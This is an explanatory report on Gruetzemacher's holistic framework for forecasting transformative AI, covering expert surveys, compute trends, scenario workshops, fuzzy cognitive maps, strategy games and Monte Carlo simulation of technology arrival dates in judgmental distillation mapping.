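# Gruetzemacher's holistic framework and judgmental distillation mapping for forecasting AI

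## What the framework is for and how its parts fit together

The holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI is a repeating procedure for estimating how artificial intelligence will develop and turning the estimates into plans. Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, proposed it in a 2019 journal article, *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*. Forecasters question experts, extend trends in data and collect scenarios. They then condense the results into a small map of future technologies with probable arrival dates, a step Gruetzemacher named judgmental distillation mapping, or JDM. Planners work from the finished map while the forecasters begin another round.

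Transformative AI here means any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life, whether or not they match human intelligence. Gruetzemacher made it the target because severe effects could well arrive before human-level AI does. His extreme case is Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services, a world in which many specialised systems together do what a single general intelligence would do. The definition leaves open how dramatic the change must be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, made it more precise by proposing three levels of societal change, the highest on the scale of the industrial revolution.

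### The complaint about dates

Gruetzemacher starts from the premise that forecasts consisting only of dates are "undesirable". He asserts this more than he argues for it, but his review of earlier work gives some reasons. One survey of machine-learning researchers gave a median of 45 years until high-level machine intelligence and 120 years until the automation of all human jobs, so a planner could take either number from it. An analysis of older predictions found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. A ministry also cannot work out from a date alone which technologies will come first or how they depend on one another.

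Gruetzemacher lists eleven earlier studies of AI forecasting. Five are surveys, four review old predictions, and one is a trend line showing that the computing power behind landmark AI systems doubled every 3.5 months between 2012 and 2018. The eleventh, Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), written for a 2016 conference, is the only framework he recognises as a predecessor. Brundage objected to asking only how long human-level AI will take. AI already far exceeded people at some tasks, and anyone worried about unemployment needs to anticipate systems that fall short of human level or simply differ from it. Brundage thought that even a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate, without dates, would help policymakers.

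Brundage's remedy was to model progress from its causes. Faster hardware improves the performance of a given algorithm and lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Better software lets developers spread a computation over more machines. Brundage also included human input, meaning both the research effort behind a system and the hand-tuning it needs (less tuning for the same performance counts as more progress). He added the relationship between sub-fields such as vision and language, since two good components do not automatically combine into one good agent. He sketched these relationships and left measuring them to later work.

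Gruetzemacher saw this as a framework based on statistical forecasts and indicators, which are measured quantities whose trends serve as signs of progress. Brundage later tried to bring scenario planning and expert judgment into formal models. This research produced no comparable framework, but Gruetzemacher took it as a sign that someone needed to combine the methods.

### The methods it draws on

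Statistical forecasting uses historical data, in the simplest case by extending a trend. It needs a reasonably long record and some reason to think the future will resemble the past. It does badly when records are short, uncertainty is large or the system is complex. Forecasters then tend to turn to judgmental forecasting, which uses people's structured opinions.

Surveys are the usual judgmental method. Experts answer separately and the cost is low, but the main difficulties are finding the right people and getting them to reply. In the Delphi technique, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously over two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Delphi only works if the experts keep taking part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used it to ask experts which questions and methods AI forecasting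 research should prioritize, and the experts wanted a wide variety of methods.

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts instead of answering a questionnaire. Each contract pays out if an event happens, and its price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The method needs a trading platform, enough traders and an unambiguous way to tell whether the event has happened. According to a comparison Gruetzemacher cites, markets do better on short-term, straightforward questions, while Delphi suits a broader range, including very uncertain ones.

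Superforecasting grew out of tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community. It statistically aggregates the estimates of people with strong forecasting records, and it has beaten prediction markets on geopolitical questions. But Gruetzemacher reports that it does no better than chance for events more than five years away, which seriously limits its use for forecasting AI decades ahead.

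In scenario analysis, participants describe several plausible futures so that an organisation can prepare for each. In the best-known versions, they attach no probabilities to these futures. The method requires imagination and time rather than data. Its weakness for AI is that there are far more possible paths than a handful of scenarios can cover.

### Why combine them, and the evidence against

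Gruetzemacher argues for combining data with expert judgment because neither is enough alone. Nobody knows which architectures future AI will use, so no historical series describes them, and extending past trends can't produce the whole forecast. Experts can fill in what the trends miss, but their judgment becomes less reliable the further ahead they look. The general forecasting literature suggests that combining forecasts from different sources helps when forecasters are unsure about the situation or the methods. It also supports letting experts adjust a statistical forecast where their knowledge of the field matters, as long as someone takes care to counter their biases. The framework applies both ideas by giving experts data to inform their judgments and having them adjust the statistical forecasts.

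He also cites contrary evidence that statistical forecasts of technology have been more accurate. One of his two sources supports this less strongly than he implies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used cost and production records for 62 technologies to test how well six formulas, given only the data up to successive past dates, predicted later costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, was the most accurate, closely followed by Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time. This is good evidence that costs can be forecast, but the study compared the formulas only with each other, not with expert forecasts. Every record also covered at least ten years of a product priced in a stable unit, and no such record exists for a technology that hasn't been invented.

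The other source is a 2012 report by Carie Mullins, who also co-wrote a published study that makes the comparison directly, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The study checked nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts beat qualitative ones, but expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at judging whether something will occur and quantitative methods at judging when. This is awkward for the framework because the simulated dates on a JDM map start from expert estimates of when the earliest technologies will arrive, which is the question experts handle less well.

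Energy research suggests a way around the problem. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, cost models have outperformed experts there too, but new technologies lack the deployment data to build such models. One team therefore asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much customising it needed, which they can judge reliably, and matched the ratings to historical rates of cost decline. For wind and solar technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. Gruetzemacher did not prescribe such questions for JDM, but the method could include them because its experts comment on trends and relationships between technologies as well as dates.

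### Three stages and a loop

The framework's diagram runs from input forecasts through judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) to strategic planning. Gruetzemacher regards four inputs as more or less essential: indicators, interviews, surveys, and tech mining (extracting signs of technical progress from patents, publications and other large bodies of text). Delphi, prediction markets, superforecasting and a workshop for mapping paths to human-level AI are optional. He expects better inputs to yield a better map, but also to require more time and more experts.

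In the JDM stage, a facilitator (one forecaster or, preferably, a team) questions experts about this material in repeated questionnaires and interviews. The facilitator then reduces the answers to a map and uses simulation to estimate dates for the technologies that depend on others. Planners receive the map and dates. The forecasters combine the qualitative findings with updated indicators to set new targets and prepare the next round, so each round should refine the questions as well as the answers.

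A round takes a lot of work, and Gruetzemacher suggests that one a year may be realistic. Experts might agree to that for a modest incentive, such as a gift card, or help with lodging if the workshop follows a conference they already attend. He thinks the loop between inputs and JDM is probably enough for researchers who want only a map and timelines. Planning is for organisations that have to act on them.

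### The planning stage

The framework fully addresses economic, political and social questions only at this point. The JDM map covers technologies, and Gruetzemacher says this narrow focus is its weakness for decision-making. He doesn't defend the order at length, but it has one practical advantage. The planning exercises need no AI experts, so the people who are hardest to recruit spend their time on technical questions alone. Technical questions are not completely separated from the others, because the inputs already include social and economic indicators. He also mentions running a second JDM process on economic and political events, with the technology map held fixed.

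Planners turn the map into two sets of scenarios. They write one set for officials and the public, as three or four broad narratives, using "intuitive logics", the approach that Royal Dutch Shell made popular in the 1970s. These narratives cover uncertainties that the technical forecast leaves out, and they suit official reports because readers can follow them without training in forecasting. Gruetzemacher hoped that backing the narratives with a rigorous forecast would make lawmakers less likely to dismiss them as far-fetched.

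Analysts get a more detailed method called scenario network mapping, developed by the Australian researcher Dennis List, which links many small scenarios into a network of paths. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, it typically uses 30 to 50 scenarios, while traditional methods use two to eight. List's "holonic principle" treats each scenario as a whole, as part of something larger and as a system of smaller parts, so an analyst can keep dividing scenarios into smaller ones. For example, a scenario about chip export controls might be divided into scenarios about enforcement, smuggling and domestic production. Such a network may contain sensitive details, so it is a poor candidate for publication. List's workshop procedure would also need changes to incorporate the JDM map, but Gruetzemacher does not specify them.

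### Strategy games

The last planning tool is a role-playing game, used to train decision-makers and refine the scenarios. There is some evidence that role-play also helps with forecasting. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite research in which people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position predicted the outcomes of conflicts badly, while groups who acted out the roles did much better.

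The game that Avin and colleagues describe had by then gone through two years of development and more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. At first, players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided the outcome. A more structured version had eight players, who ran the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they negotiated, took public and secret actions, and assigned scarce AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", in which early technologies unlock later ones. The tree looks much like a JDM map, but the designers drew it up themselves, so the games don't test the forecasting stages.

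This version grew into Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Technology companies nearly always raced when research was public. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Facilitators explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, but in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop jointly, defections were common.

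The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that all this pushes the stories in particular directions, and it would be a mistake to read the frequencies as probabilities. The games look more useful as training material and as a source of scenarios.

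Two of the game designers' observations are relevant to the framework. They had made technology in the game advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to shake players' expectations, and by 2024 they found that the faster pace had been more accurate. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the leading factor in Chinese action against Taiwan, which led to the seizure of Taiwan's chip factories and set Western AI companies back significantly. In those games, politics changed when technology arrived, but Gruetzemacher's 2019 design describes no route from the planning stage back to the map, so the map could not reflect such a delay until the next round of inputs.

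### When to use it instead of a survey

A survey is a quicker and far cheaper way to get a rough date or a sense of how much experts disagree. The full process makes sense when a decision depends on how AI develops as well as when it arrives, for example when deciding which technology to regulate first or which early development should trigger a change of plan. It also suits an organisation that will face the same decisions again next year and can reuse the map. Gruetzemacher thought that AI companies, their joint body the Partnership on AI, and well-funded non-profits were best placed to recruit the experts, and that a single forecaster could build a limited map as a trial. Survey results are one of the essential inputs to the full process, so a planner can start with a survey and do the rest later.

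## Collecting the inputs

Gruetzemacher lets the forecaster decide which inputs to use and how to get them, but each round of the framework needs at least a set of scenarios and a mapping of indicators. Surveys, interviews and tech mining are almost as important, and the rest are optional. Even the scenario workshop is optional, because a forecaster can also draw scenarios from interviews or reuse those from an earlier round.

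The inputs depend on each other in a way that implies a working order, though Gruetzemacher doesn't set one. Indicators and tech mining come first because they provide data for experts to comment on. A survey then shows where opinion is divided, and interviews and scenarios help explain why. Delphi panels and prediction markets fit best at the end because they need precise questions, which the earlier inputs help the forecaster write.

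### Indicators and tech mining

Technology indicators track the technology itself, while social indicators track the economy, population or education of the society around it. A technology indicator should measure how well the technology does its job, apply to the older technologies being replaced as well as to the new one, and have enough data to calculate its past values. Often no indicator meets all three criteria, and the forecaster has to use the one that comes closest.

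In 2019 Gruetzemacher thought the best candidate trend for AI might be the one in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It estimated how many additions and multiplications were used to train well-known AI systems. Any learning program performs these operations, so the measure applies to both old and new systems. The data were also adequate. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012, and later added rougher estimates going back to 1959.

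The trend does less well on the first test, because computing power is an input to an AI system, not a measure of what the system can do. OpenAI called it one input to progress, alongside algorithms and data, though more of it did seem to improve performance predictably in many areas. A forecaster watching only the largest training runs would have overlooked the transformer, the 2017 design on which modern language models are built. According to OpenAI's analysis, training it took about a 900th of the computing power estimated for an earlier translation system.

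Even a good indicator can be miscopied. Gruetzemacher's 2019 article gives the doubling time of AI training compute as 3.5 months in the text but 18 months in a summary table. The text is right. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves OpenAI's original wording, which gives 3.5 months for AI training and, for comparison, 18 months for Moore's law. The Moore's law figure was probably copied into the table by mistake. (Later copies of OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) give 3.4 months and two years instead.) Over five years, doubling every 18 months means a tenfold increase, while doubling every 3.5 months means an increase of more than 140,000 times, so experts shown the wrong figure would be judging much slower growth.

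The correct figure was also a poor predictor of later growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out within two months that experiments growing at this rate would soon become too expensive. Growth slowed but remained very fast. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it knows of is for xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which used about 5×10^26 operations. At the 2018 rate, the largest run by then would have been more than ten thousand times bigger. Growth may slow again after 2027, because part of it has come from longer training runs and Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months not to be worthwhile.

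Gruetzemacher uses many indicators because any single measure is weak. Tech mining is one way to get them, and the literature he cites contains nearly 200 proposed indicators for emerging technologies. But he knew of no one who had used publication data to map AI in the way he wanted, and he was unsure what kind of map would help experts. Each existing program for mapping science produces a different picture. He later tried analyzing publications, among other techniques, in his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020).

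### The 2018 expert survey

Gruetzemacher had already run a survey of the kind the framework calls for, with Paradice and Lee, and they reported it in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached randomly selected attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large general meetings, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was a smaller meeting on human-level AI (HLAI). They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from HLAI.

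The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, rather than terms such as AGI, which people understand differently. A job consists of many tasks, so AI might be able to do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered the entire possible range, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little value in them as quantitative forecasts.

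Respondents then gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of five levels. Three levels concerned narrow systems, each built for its own kind of task, which would cover the given share of tasks between them. The other two concerned a single broadly capable system. These were the median answers, in years from 2018:

| Level of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
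|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

These numbers are out of date because the respondents answered two years before GPT-3. The format is still useful because three points are enough to fit a probability distribution to each person's answer, and the later simulation requires distributions.

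The survey's 15-year forecast for automating 99% of tasks needs checking before anyone reuses it. It comes from the abstract of the journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), which gives median forecasts of 10 years for a 10% chance of automating 90% of tasks and 15 years for a 10% chance of automating 99%. The 2019 results also give 10 years for 90% of tasks, but 25 or 30 years for 99%. In the 2019 table, 15 years is the forecast for a broad system that can do 90% of tasks.

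Attendees of the HLAI conference expected every level sooner than other attendees did, and gave narrower ranges. If the regression used natural logarithms, its coefficients imply that their median forecasts for the four harder levels were roughly half as many years away. The gap was smaller and statistically weaker for narrow systems doing half of all tasks. The journal version likewise reports that the groups had similar expectations for the coming decade but clearly differed over the more extreme levels. An overall median therefore depends partly on how many people the forecaster recruits at each conference.

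The survey also included four calibration questions. These normally concern events that will soon be settled, so that a forecaster can see whose probabilities are reliable and give those people more weight. Some of the outcomes were still unknown, so the team instead flagged anyone who had answered a calibration question with 0% or 100%, on the assumption that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. They flagged 41 of the 157 respondents they counted as experts. Adding the flag to the statistical model improved its fit for the most extreme level but not consistently for the others, and the team called the result inconclusive. Still, facilitators have good reason to include such questions, because about a quarter of the experts claimed certainty about something unsettled.

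One forecast in the survey can already be compared with events. Respondents saw OpenAI's compute chart, and their combined forecast gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting ten years. If "the trend" means the rate of doubling, it ended well short of that. Seeing the chart may have made the experts too confident that the trend would continue, but we can't be sure without a comparison group that didn't see it. The whole framework carries this risk because it relies on showing experts trend lines and asking for corrections.

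### Mapping scenarios in a workshop

The optional scenario workshop grew out of a disappointing 2009 meeting, where a small group of AGI researchers tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI with a planning technique that companies use to coordinate research. They arranged milestones on a grid, with individual capability on one axis and social and cultural engagement on the other. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, the organisers had hoped for a clear route but found many, with no way to tell at the outset which was easiest. Participants also struggled to agree on a direction because each preferred the roadmap that suited their own AGI design.

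The roadmap had some value. More than half of it consisted of video games, reading and school-level tasks, and AI had advanced impressively at these by 2019, though Gruetzemacher and Paradice concede that the amount of true progress is debatable. They concluded that the next attempt should map many connected paths, and they chose Dennis List's scenario network mapping (SNM) as the starting point.

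Participants in SNM build event trees, in which a possible event is the trunk, its causes are the roots and its outcomes are the branches. List (2007), in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, starts from the principle that nothing happens for a single reason and that an event rarely has only one outcome. Participants link two trees when an outcome of one event is a cause of the other. An exercise typically collects about 200 events, which is too many to take in, so the group merges them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios.

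In the AGI version, technologies take the place of events. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend 15 to 20 experts, with ten as the minimum for a diversity of views, because larger groups become slow and chaotic. List's four half-day workshops can be spread over a month, but outside experts are unlikely to come back every week, so the AGI version fits into two days:

1. In the first workshop, of about three hours, participants name the core technologies behind current AI and split into a team for each. The teams list recent milestones, and everyone votes on them with stickers. Each team then builds event trees around the most important milestones, with causes on the left and outcomes on the right, and the facilitator connects the trees on the wall with ribbon.
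2. The second takes about five hours. Participants describe different ways in which AGI might arrive. One group works forward from the present to technologies that are likely to contribute, while another works backward from the imagined arrivals. They merge the duplicates, and small teams build an event tree for each technology.
3. In the third, also about five hours long, participants revise their work and the facilitator connects the trees. The group votes on which trees and parts matter most, then combines or removes the rest. Small teams fill gaps between paths and break down technologies that are still too vague.
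4. The last workshop takes about three hours. Participants vote on the additions and settle the map. They then propose milestones for each group of future technologies, and drop the ones that attract little support.

The result is a lattice of technologies with a layer of milestones, and it has no dates or probabilities. In List's final workshop, participants instead asked who could make one event lead to another and why they would want to, then traced those motives back to people's values and worldviews. Replacing this analysis with milestones suits a framework that leaves politics to the planning stage, but the map then contains no explanation of why anyone would pursue one path over another. The repeated voting is also a weakness, because a path that only one participant believes in will probably disappear, even if that participant is right.

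When Gruetzemacher and Paradice published the method, they had held only one development workshop, with early-career AGI researchers. Most participants found it illuminating and valuable. Their response is encouraging for recruitment, but it isn't evidence that the map was accurate or that senior researchers would produce a similar one.

### Choosing the experts

Gruetzemacher advises forecasters to decide which perspectives they need before looking for experts. The most knowledgeable people should cover the vital perspectives, while a less specialised expert or published material may be enough for the less important ones. He also looks for people with breadth, imagination and the ability to extrapolate from present knowledge, though these qualities are harder to identify than a publication record.

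Cost limits the choice, especially for academic forecasters, who may have little to offer busy researchers. Non-response shrinks the sample further. The 2018 team reported an overall completion rate of 40.4%, but that rate covers only people who had already agreed to take part and leaves out anyone who declined on the spot. The team's separate rates for the conferences, 37.5% for ICML and IJCAI and 50.6% for HLAI, don't match its counts, which give 41.6% and 37.5% respectively.

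A company can avoid much of this by questioning its own staff, but colleagues are likely to share assumptions about which approach will work. Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggest that organisations running the workshop invite well-informed outsiders. However, Gruetzemacher cites the view that only people working closely on advanced AI may be qualified to forecast it, and he allows that a deliberately biased sample could sometimes be desirable. The choice of experts can matter a lot. In the HLAI results, the people closest to the subject gave much earlier dates, and it isn't clear from the survey whether they knew more or were more optimistic. A facilitator who records each expert's employer and field can at least calculate the dates separately for each group.

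## Building the map and simulating dates

The forecasters now have survey answers, trend lines, interview notes and scenarios, which is far too much for a planner to use directly. Gruetzemacher's solution is a directed graph, a diagram in which each point is a technology or event and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. He uses "scenario mapping techniques" to mean methods that draw scenarios this way and don't strictly limit how many scenarios there are. He found three such methods in the planning literature and added judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) as a fourth.

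### Four kinds of map

Cognitive maps are the simplest. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced them in the 1970s to record what people believe about causes. Someone who thinks that cheaper chips lead to better language models draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the 1980s Bart Kosko made these maps computable by adding numbers, creating the fuzzy cognitive map (FCM). Each concept on an FCM has a value from 0 to 1, so it can be partly present, and each arrow has a weight from −1 to 1 that shows how strongly one concept increases or decreases another. Scenario network mapping (SNM), the workshop method, includes many more scenarios than either kind of map but doesn't assign numbers to them.

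Gruetzemacher compared the four in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*:

| Technique | Scenarios | Numerical results? | Main strength | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive map | 8 to 24 | No | Quick workshops, useful across several organisations | Weak scenario development, little rigour |
| FCM | 8 to 18 | Yes | Flexible, combines several people's cognitive maps | Limited quantitative and judgmental value |
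| SNM | 30 to 50 | No | Complex cases with many scenarios | Slow, needs 15 to 20 experts |
| JDM | 6 to 30 | Yes | Complex cases that need probabilistic forecasts | Expensive, needs a diverse set of experts |

He concluded that only JDM can produce probabilistic forecasts for a large number of complex scenarios. "Large" is an overstatement, because the smallest typical SNM map is as big as the largest JDM map, and elsewhere in the article he expects a JDM map to have six to twenty technologies, about the size of an FCM. The JDM row also describes a method he was only proposing. Still, dates with probabilities would be a useful addition if the method can produce them. A group that only wants to see how the paths connect could stop at SNM, and a few organisations comparing their assumptions could draw a cognitive map much more quickly.

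Earlier in 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice preferred SNM for mapping paths to human-level AI, but they also liked that FCMs can use expert opinion together with technology and economic indicators. They thought other mapping techniques could probably do the same. Jetter and Kok (2014), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*, had made a similar case for FCMs, adding that the maps reveal people's unstated assumptions. They noted that futures researchers had still been slow to adopt FCMs.

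### Why a fuzzy cognitive map doesn't give dates

An FCM looks like a natural forecasting tool because a modeller can run it forward step by step. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give the standard updating formula, which in slightly different notation is:

$$x_j(t+1) = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i(t)\right)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the value of concept $j$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from concept $i$ to concept $j$. The modeller multiplies the current value of each cause by the weight of its arrow and adds the results. The function $f$ then maps the total, $s$, back into the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is the S-shaped function $f(s) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda s})$, where $\lambda$ sets the steepness.

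Suppose technologies A and B each have an arrow of weight 0.5 to technology C, and $\lambda$ is 1. C's next value is 0.73 if A and B are both fully present, 0.62 with only one of them, and 0.5 with neither. These values rank the three situations sensibly, but they aren't dates or probabilities. A technology with none of its causes in place shouldn't have an even chance of existing.

The steps don't supply the missing dates. Nápoles, Vanhoenshoven and Vanhoof (2018), in *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning*, found no academic agreement on what a step means. In most simulations, modellers ignore the question and look at where the values settle. The software presented in *FCMpy* (2021), for example, ends a run when the values of interest have almost stopped changing or after a maximum number of steps. Forecasters working with time series treat each step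 as the interval between two observations, but there are no observations of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Nápoles and colleagues also point out that some maps settle on the same final values whatever the starting point. On such a map, changing the starting values of A and B would not change the final value of C.

Researchers have tried to add time to these maps. According to *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Neutrosophic Cognitive Maps*, each step in Carvalho and Tome's rule-based version represents a fixed period, which the modeller chooses to suit the system. For AI, an expert might then have to judge how much A advances C in one year, which is harder than judging whether A matters. Another version puts a delay on each arrow. *Expert views on low-carbon transition strategies for the Dutch solar sector* applies this version, and its results depended strongly on expectations about the wider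 economy and society. *Fuzzy Stochastic Timed Petri Nets for Causal properties representation* (2020) points out that maps with delayed arrows cannot require two or more causes to act together. This limitation matters a great deal here because an advanced AI system may well need several components at once.

### The JDM procedure

Gruetzemacher describes a JDM map as equivalent in its characteristics to an FCM, with technologies as the concepts. The dates come from a separate simulation. His account amounts to seven steps:

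1. **Break up the inputs.** The facilitator starts with historical data and statistical forecasts, expert forecasts, and scenarios. The data and scenarios usually arrive as large maps, so the facilitator takes them apart into pieces that an expert can absorb.
2. **Write the questions.** Unless every expert sees everything, someone has to decide who gets which piece and write individual questionnaires and interview questions. Experts comment on the scenarios and forecasts, and on how these relate to each other. Gruetzemacher expects that most questions may concern qualitative material.
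3. **Question the experts in rounds.** The facilitator alternates questionnaires and interviews, and can put one expert's concerns to another. Gruetzemacher recommends allowing plenty of time but doesn't say how many rounds to hold or when to stop.
4. **Reduce the answers to a small map.** The text suggests 6 to 20 technologies and the comparison table 6 to 30, with no fundamental upper limit. A facilitator could divide technologies further, even down to the automation of particular jobs, but each division adds to the cost.
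5. **Forecast the input nodes.** These are the technologies that existing methods can forecast directly. A Delphi panel, prediction market or team of superforecasters will do, as long as the result is a full probability distribution and not a single date.
6. **Have experts judge the links.** They decide which technologies contribute to which others, and how strongly.
7. **Simulate the rest.** A computer uses the input distributions and the links to estimate dates for the higher-order nodes, meaning the technologies that depend on others and are too remote to forecast directly.

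Gruetzemacher illustrates the questioning with an extrapolated trend in a social indicator. The facilitator shows an expert the trend line and asks whether the extrapolation is reasonable. An expert who disagrees explains why and proposes a better trend. The facilitator can then ask which economic realities govern the indicator, and whether they could change enough over a much longer period for it to reach the milestones on the chart. Later questions might raise other experts' objections, or ask why AI research should or shouldn't resemble nuclear physics or rocket science.

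This gets much more out of an expert than asking for a date, because the facilitator learns from the expert's reasons what would change the forecast. But the line may sway the answer, as with the compute chart in the 2018 survey. A facilitator could check for this by asking some experts to draw their own line before they see the extrapolation.

Gruetzemacher's article includes a sample map with histograms of simulated dates for next-generation adaptive learning and natural language understanding. He says the map is not a forecast. The input dates came from randomly assigned normal distributions (bell curves), and he expected a real map to use distributions based on expert opinion.

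The difference matters because expert forecasts are often lopsided. The 2018 survey asked when narrow systems would do 90% of human tasks. A normal curve that matches the experts' median answers for 10% and 50% probability reaches 90% at year 40, ten years earlier than the experts' answer. It also gives a chance of nearly 2% that such systems had arrived before the survey.

### A worked example

An example invented for this report shows what the simulation does. Technologies A and B are input nodes. Experts give each technology a 25% chance of arriving in each of years 5, 10, 15 and 20. Engineers need three years to combine A and B into technology C.

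In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random date for each input from its distribution, works out the consequences, and repeats this thousands of times. With only four possible years, two coin tosses per technology are enough to do it by hand. Three draws might go like this:

| Draw | A arrives | B arrives | Both exist from | C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 10 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
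| 2 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 23 |
| 3 | Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 15 | Year 18 |

The middle result is year 18. Three draws are far too few to rely on, but this example is simple enough to calculate exactly. A and B each have a 50% chance of arriving by year 10. If they are independent, meaning that knowing when one arrives doesn't help predict when the other will, the chance that both exist by then is 50% of 50%, or 25%.

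The chance that C can start by year 10 is quite different under two other assumptions. If A and B always arrive together, the second adds no further delay and the chance is 50%. If A and B are independent and C needs only one of them, the chance is 75%, because C has to wait only if both are late, which has a 25% chance. The table gives the chance that everything C needs exists by each year, not counting the three years of integration. The median is the first year in which that chance reaches 50%.

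| Assumption | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both, independent | 6.25% | 25% | 56.25% | 100% | Year 15 |
| Needs both, always together | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Year 10 |
| Needs either, independent | 43.75% | 75% | 93.75% | 100% | Year 10 |

Integration moves the median date for C itself to year 18 in the first case and year 13 in the other two. In the first row, A and B each have a median of year 10, but there is only a one in four chance that both occur by then. A simulation accounts for this, whereas combining only the medians would put both at year 10.

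### Turning link strengths into dates

The example works because it specifies that C arrives three years after the later of A and B. Gruetzemacher's article gives no such rule. The arrows on his sample map have weights for the strength of each causal relationship, and he says that the simulation uses these relationships, but the article doesn't explain how a weight affects a date. He refers readers to an online notebook for the sample calculations, so the procedure is in the code. For a more detailed explanation of the mapping techniques, Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer readers to his 2020 dissertation.

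The choice of rule can matter as much as the experts' answers. Suppose the experts give A's link to C a weight of 0.75 and B's a weight of 0.25, and in one draw A arrives in year 5 and B in year 15. A forecaster who uses the weights to average the two dates gets year 7.5, before B exists. Another might let work on C begin once the weights of the available technologies add up to some threshold. Work then begins in year 5 if the threshold is 0.5, but ten years later if it is 0.9.

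This fault would show up if two forecasters simulated the same map and got different dates. A team can check for it in advance by simulating the map under several rules and reporting how much the dates change. It would be even better to ask experts questions that lead directly to a rule, such as whether C is impossible without B, what could replace B, and how long integration would take.

### Technologies that arrive together

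Gruetzemacher says little about whether the dates of the input nodes depend on each other, though they very likely do. Cheaper computing would bring many AI technologies forward, and a long chip shortage would delay most of them. Dependence could also run the other way, if two technologies, A and B, compete for the same researchers and an early success for one holds back the other. In the extreme case, A arrives in year 5 only when B arrives in year 20, and in year 10 only when B arrives in year 15, so the chance that both exist by year 10 is zero. The separate forecasts for A and B are therefore compatible with any chance from 0% to 50%, and independence gives only one value in that range.

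The problem grows with the number of technologies C needs. If it needed six like A and B, the chance of having them all by year 10 would be 1.6% if they were independent and 50% if they always arrived together. A simulation that draws each date separately will therefore tend to place ambitious technologies too far in the future when their components share a common cause.

JDM makes this harder to fix because many of the common causes are political, social or resource-related, and so don't appear on the map. Experts may consider a chip shortage when forecasting both A and B, but separate distributions for A and B don't include the fact that it would be the same shortage. One remedy is to simulate the shared event first, then draw the dates of A and B based on the result. Another is to ask each expert how the forecast for B would change if A arrived in year 5. If it would change a lot, the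 assumption of independence is wrong. In later rounds, the error would show up as technologies arriving in clusters, with most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

### Paths that nobody drew

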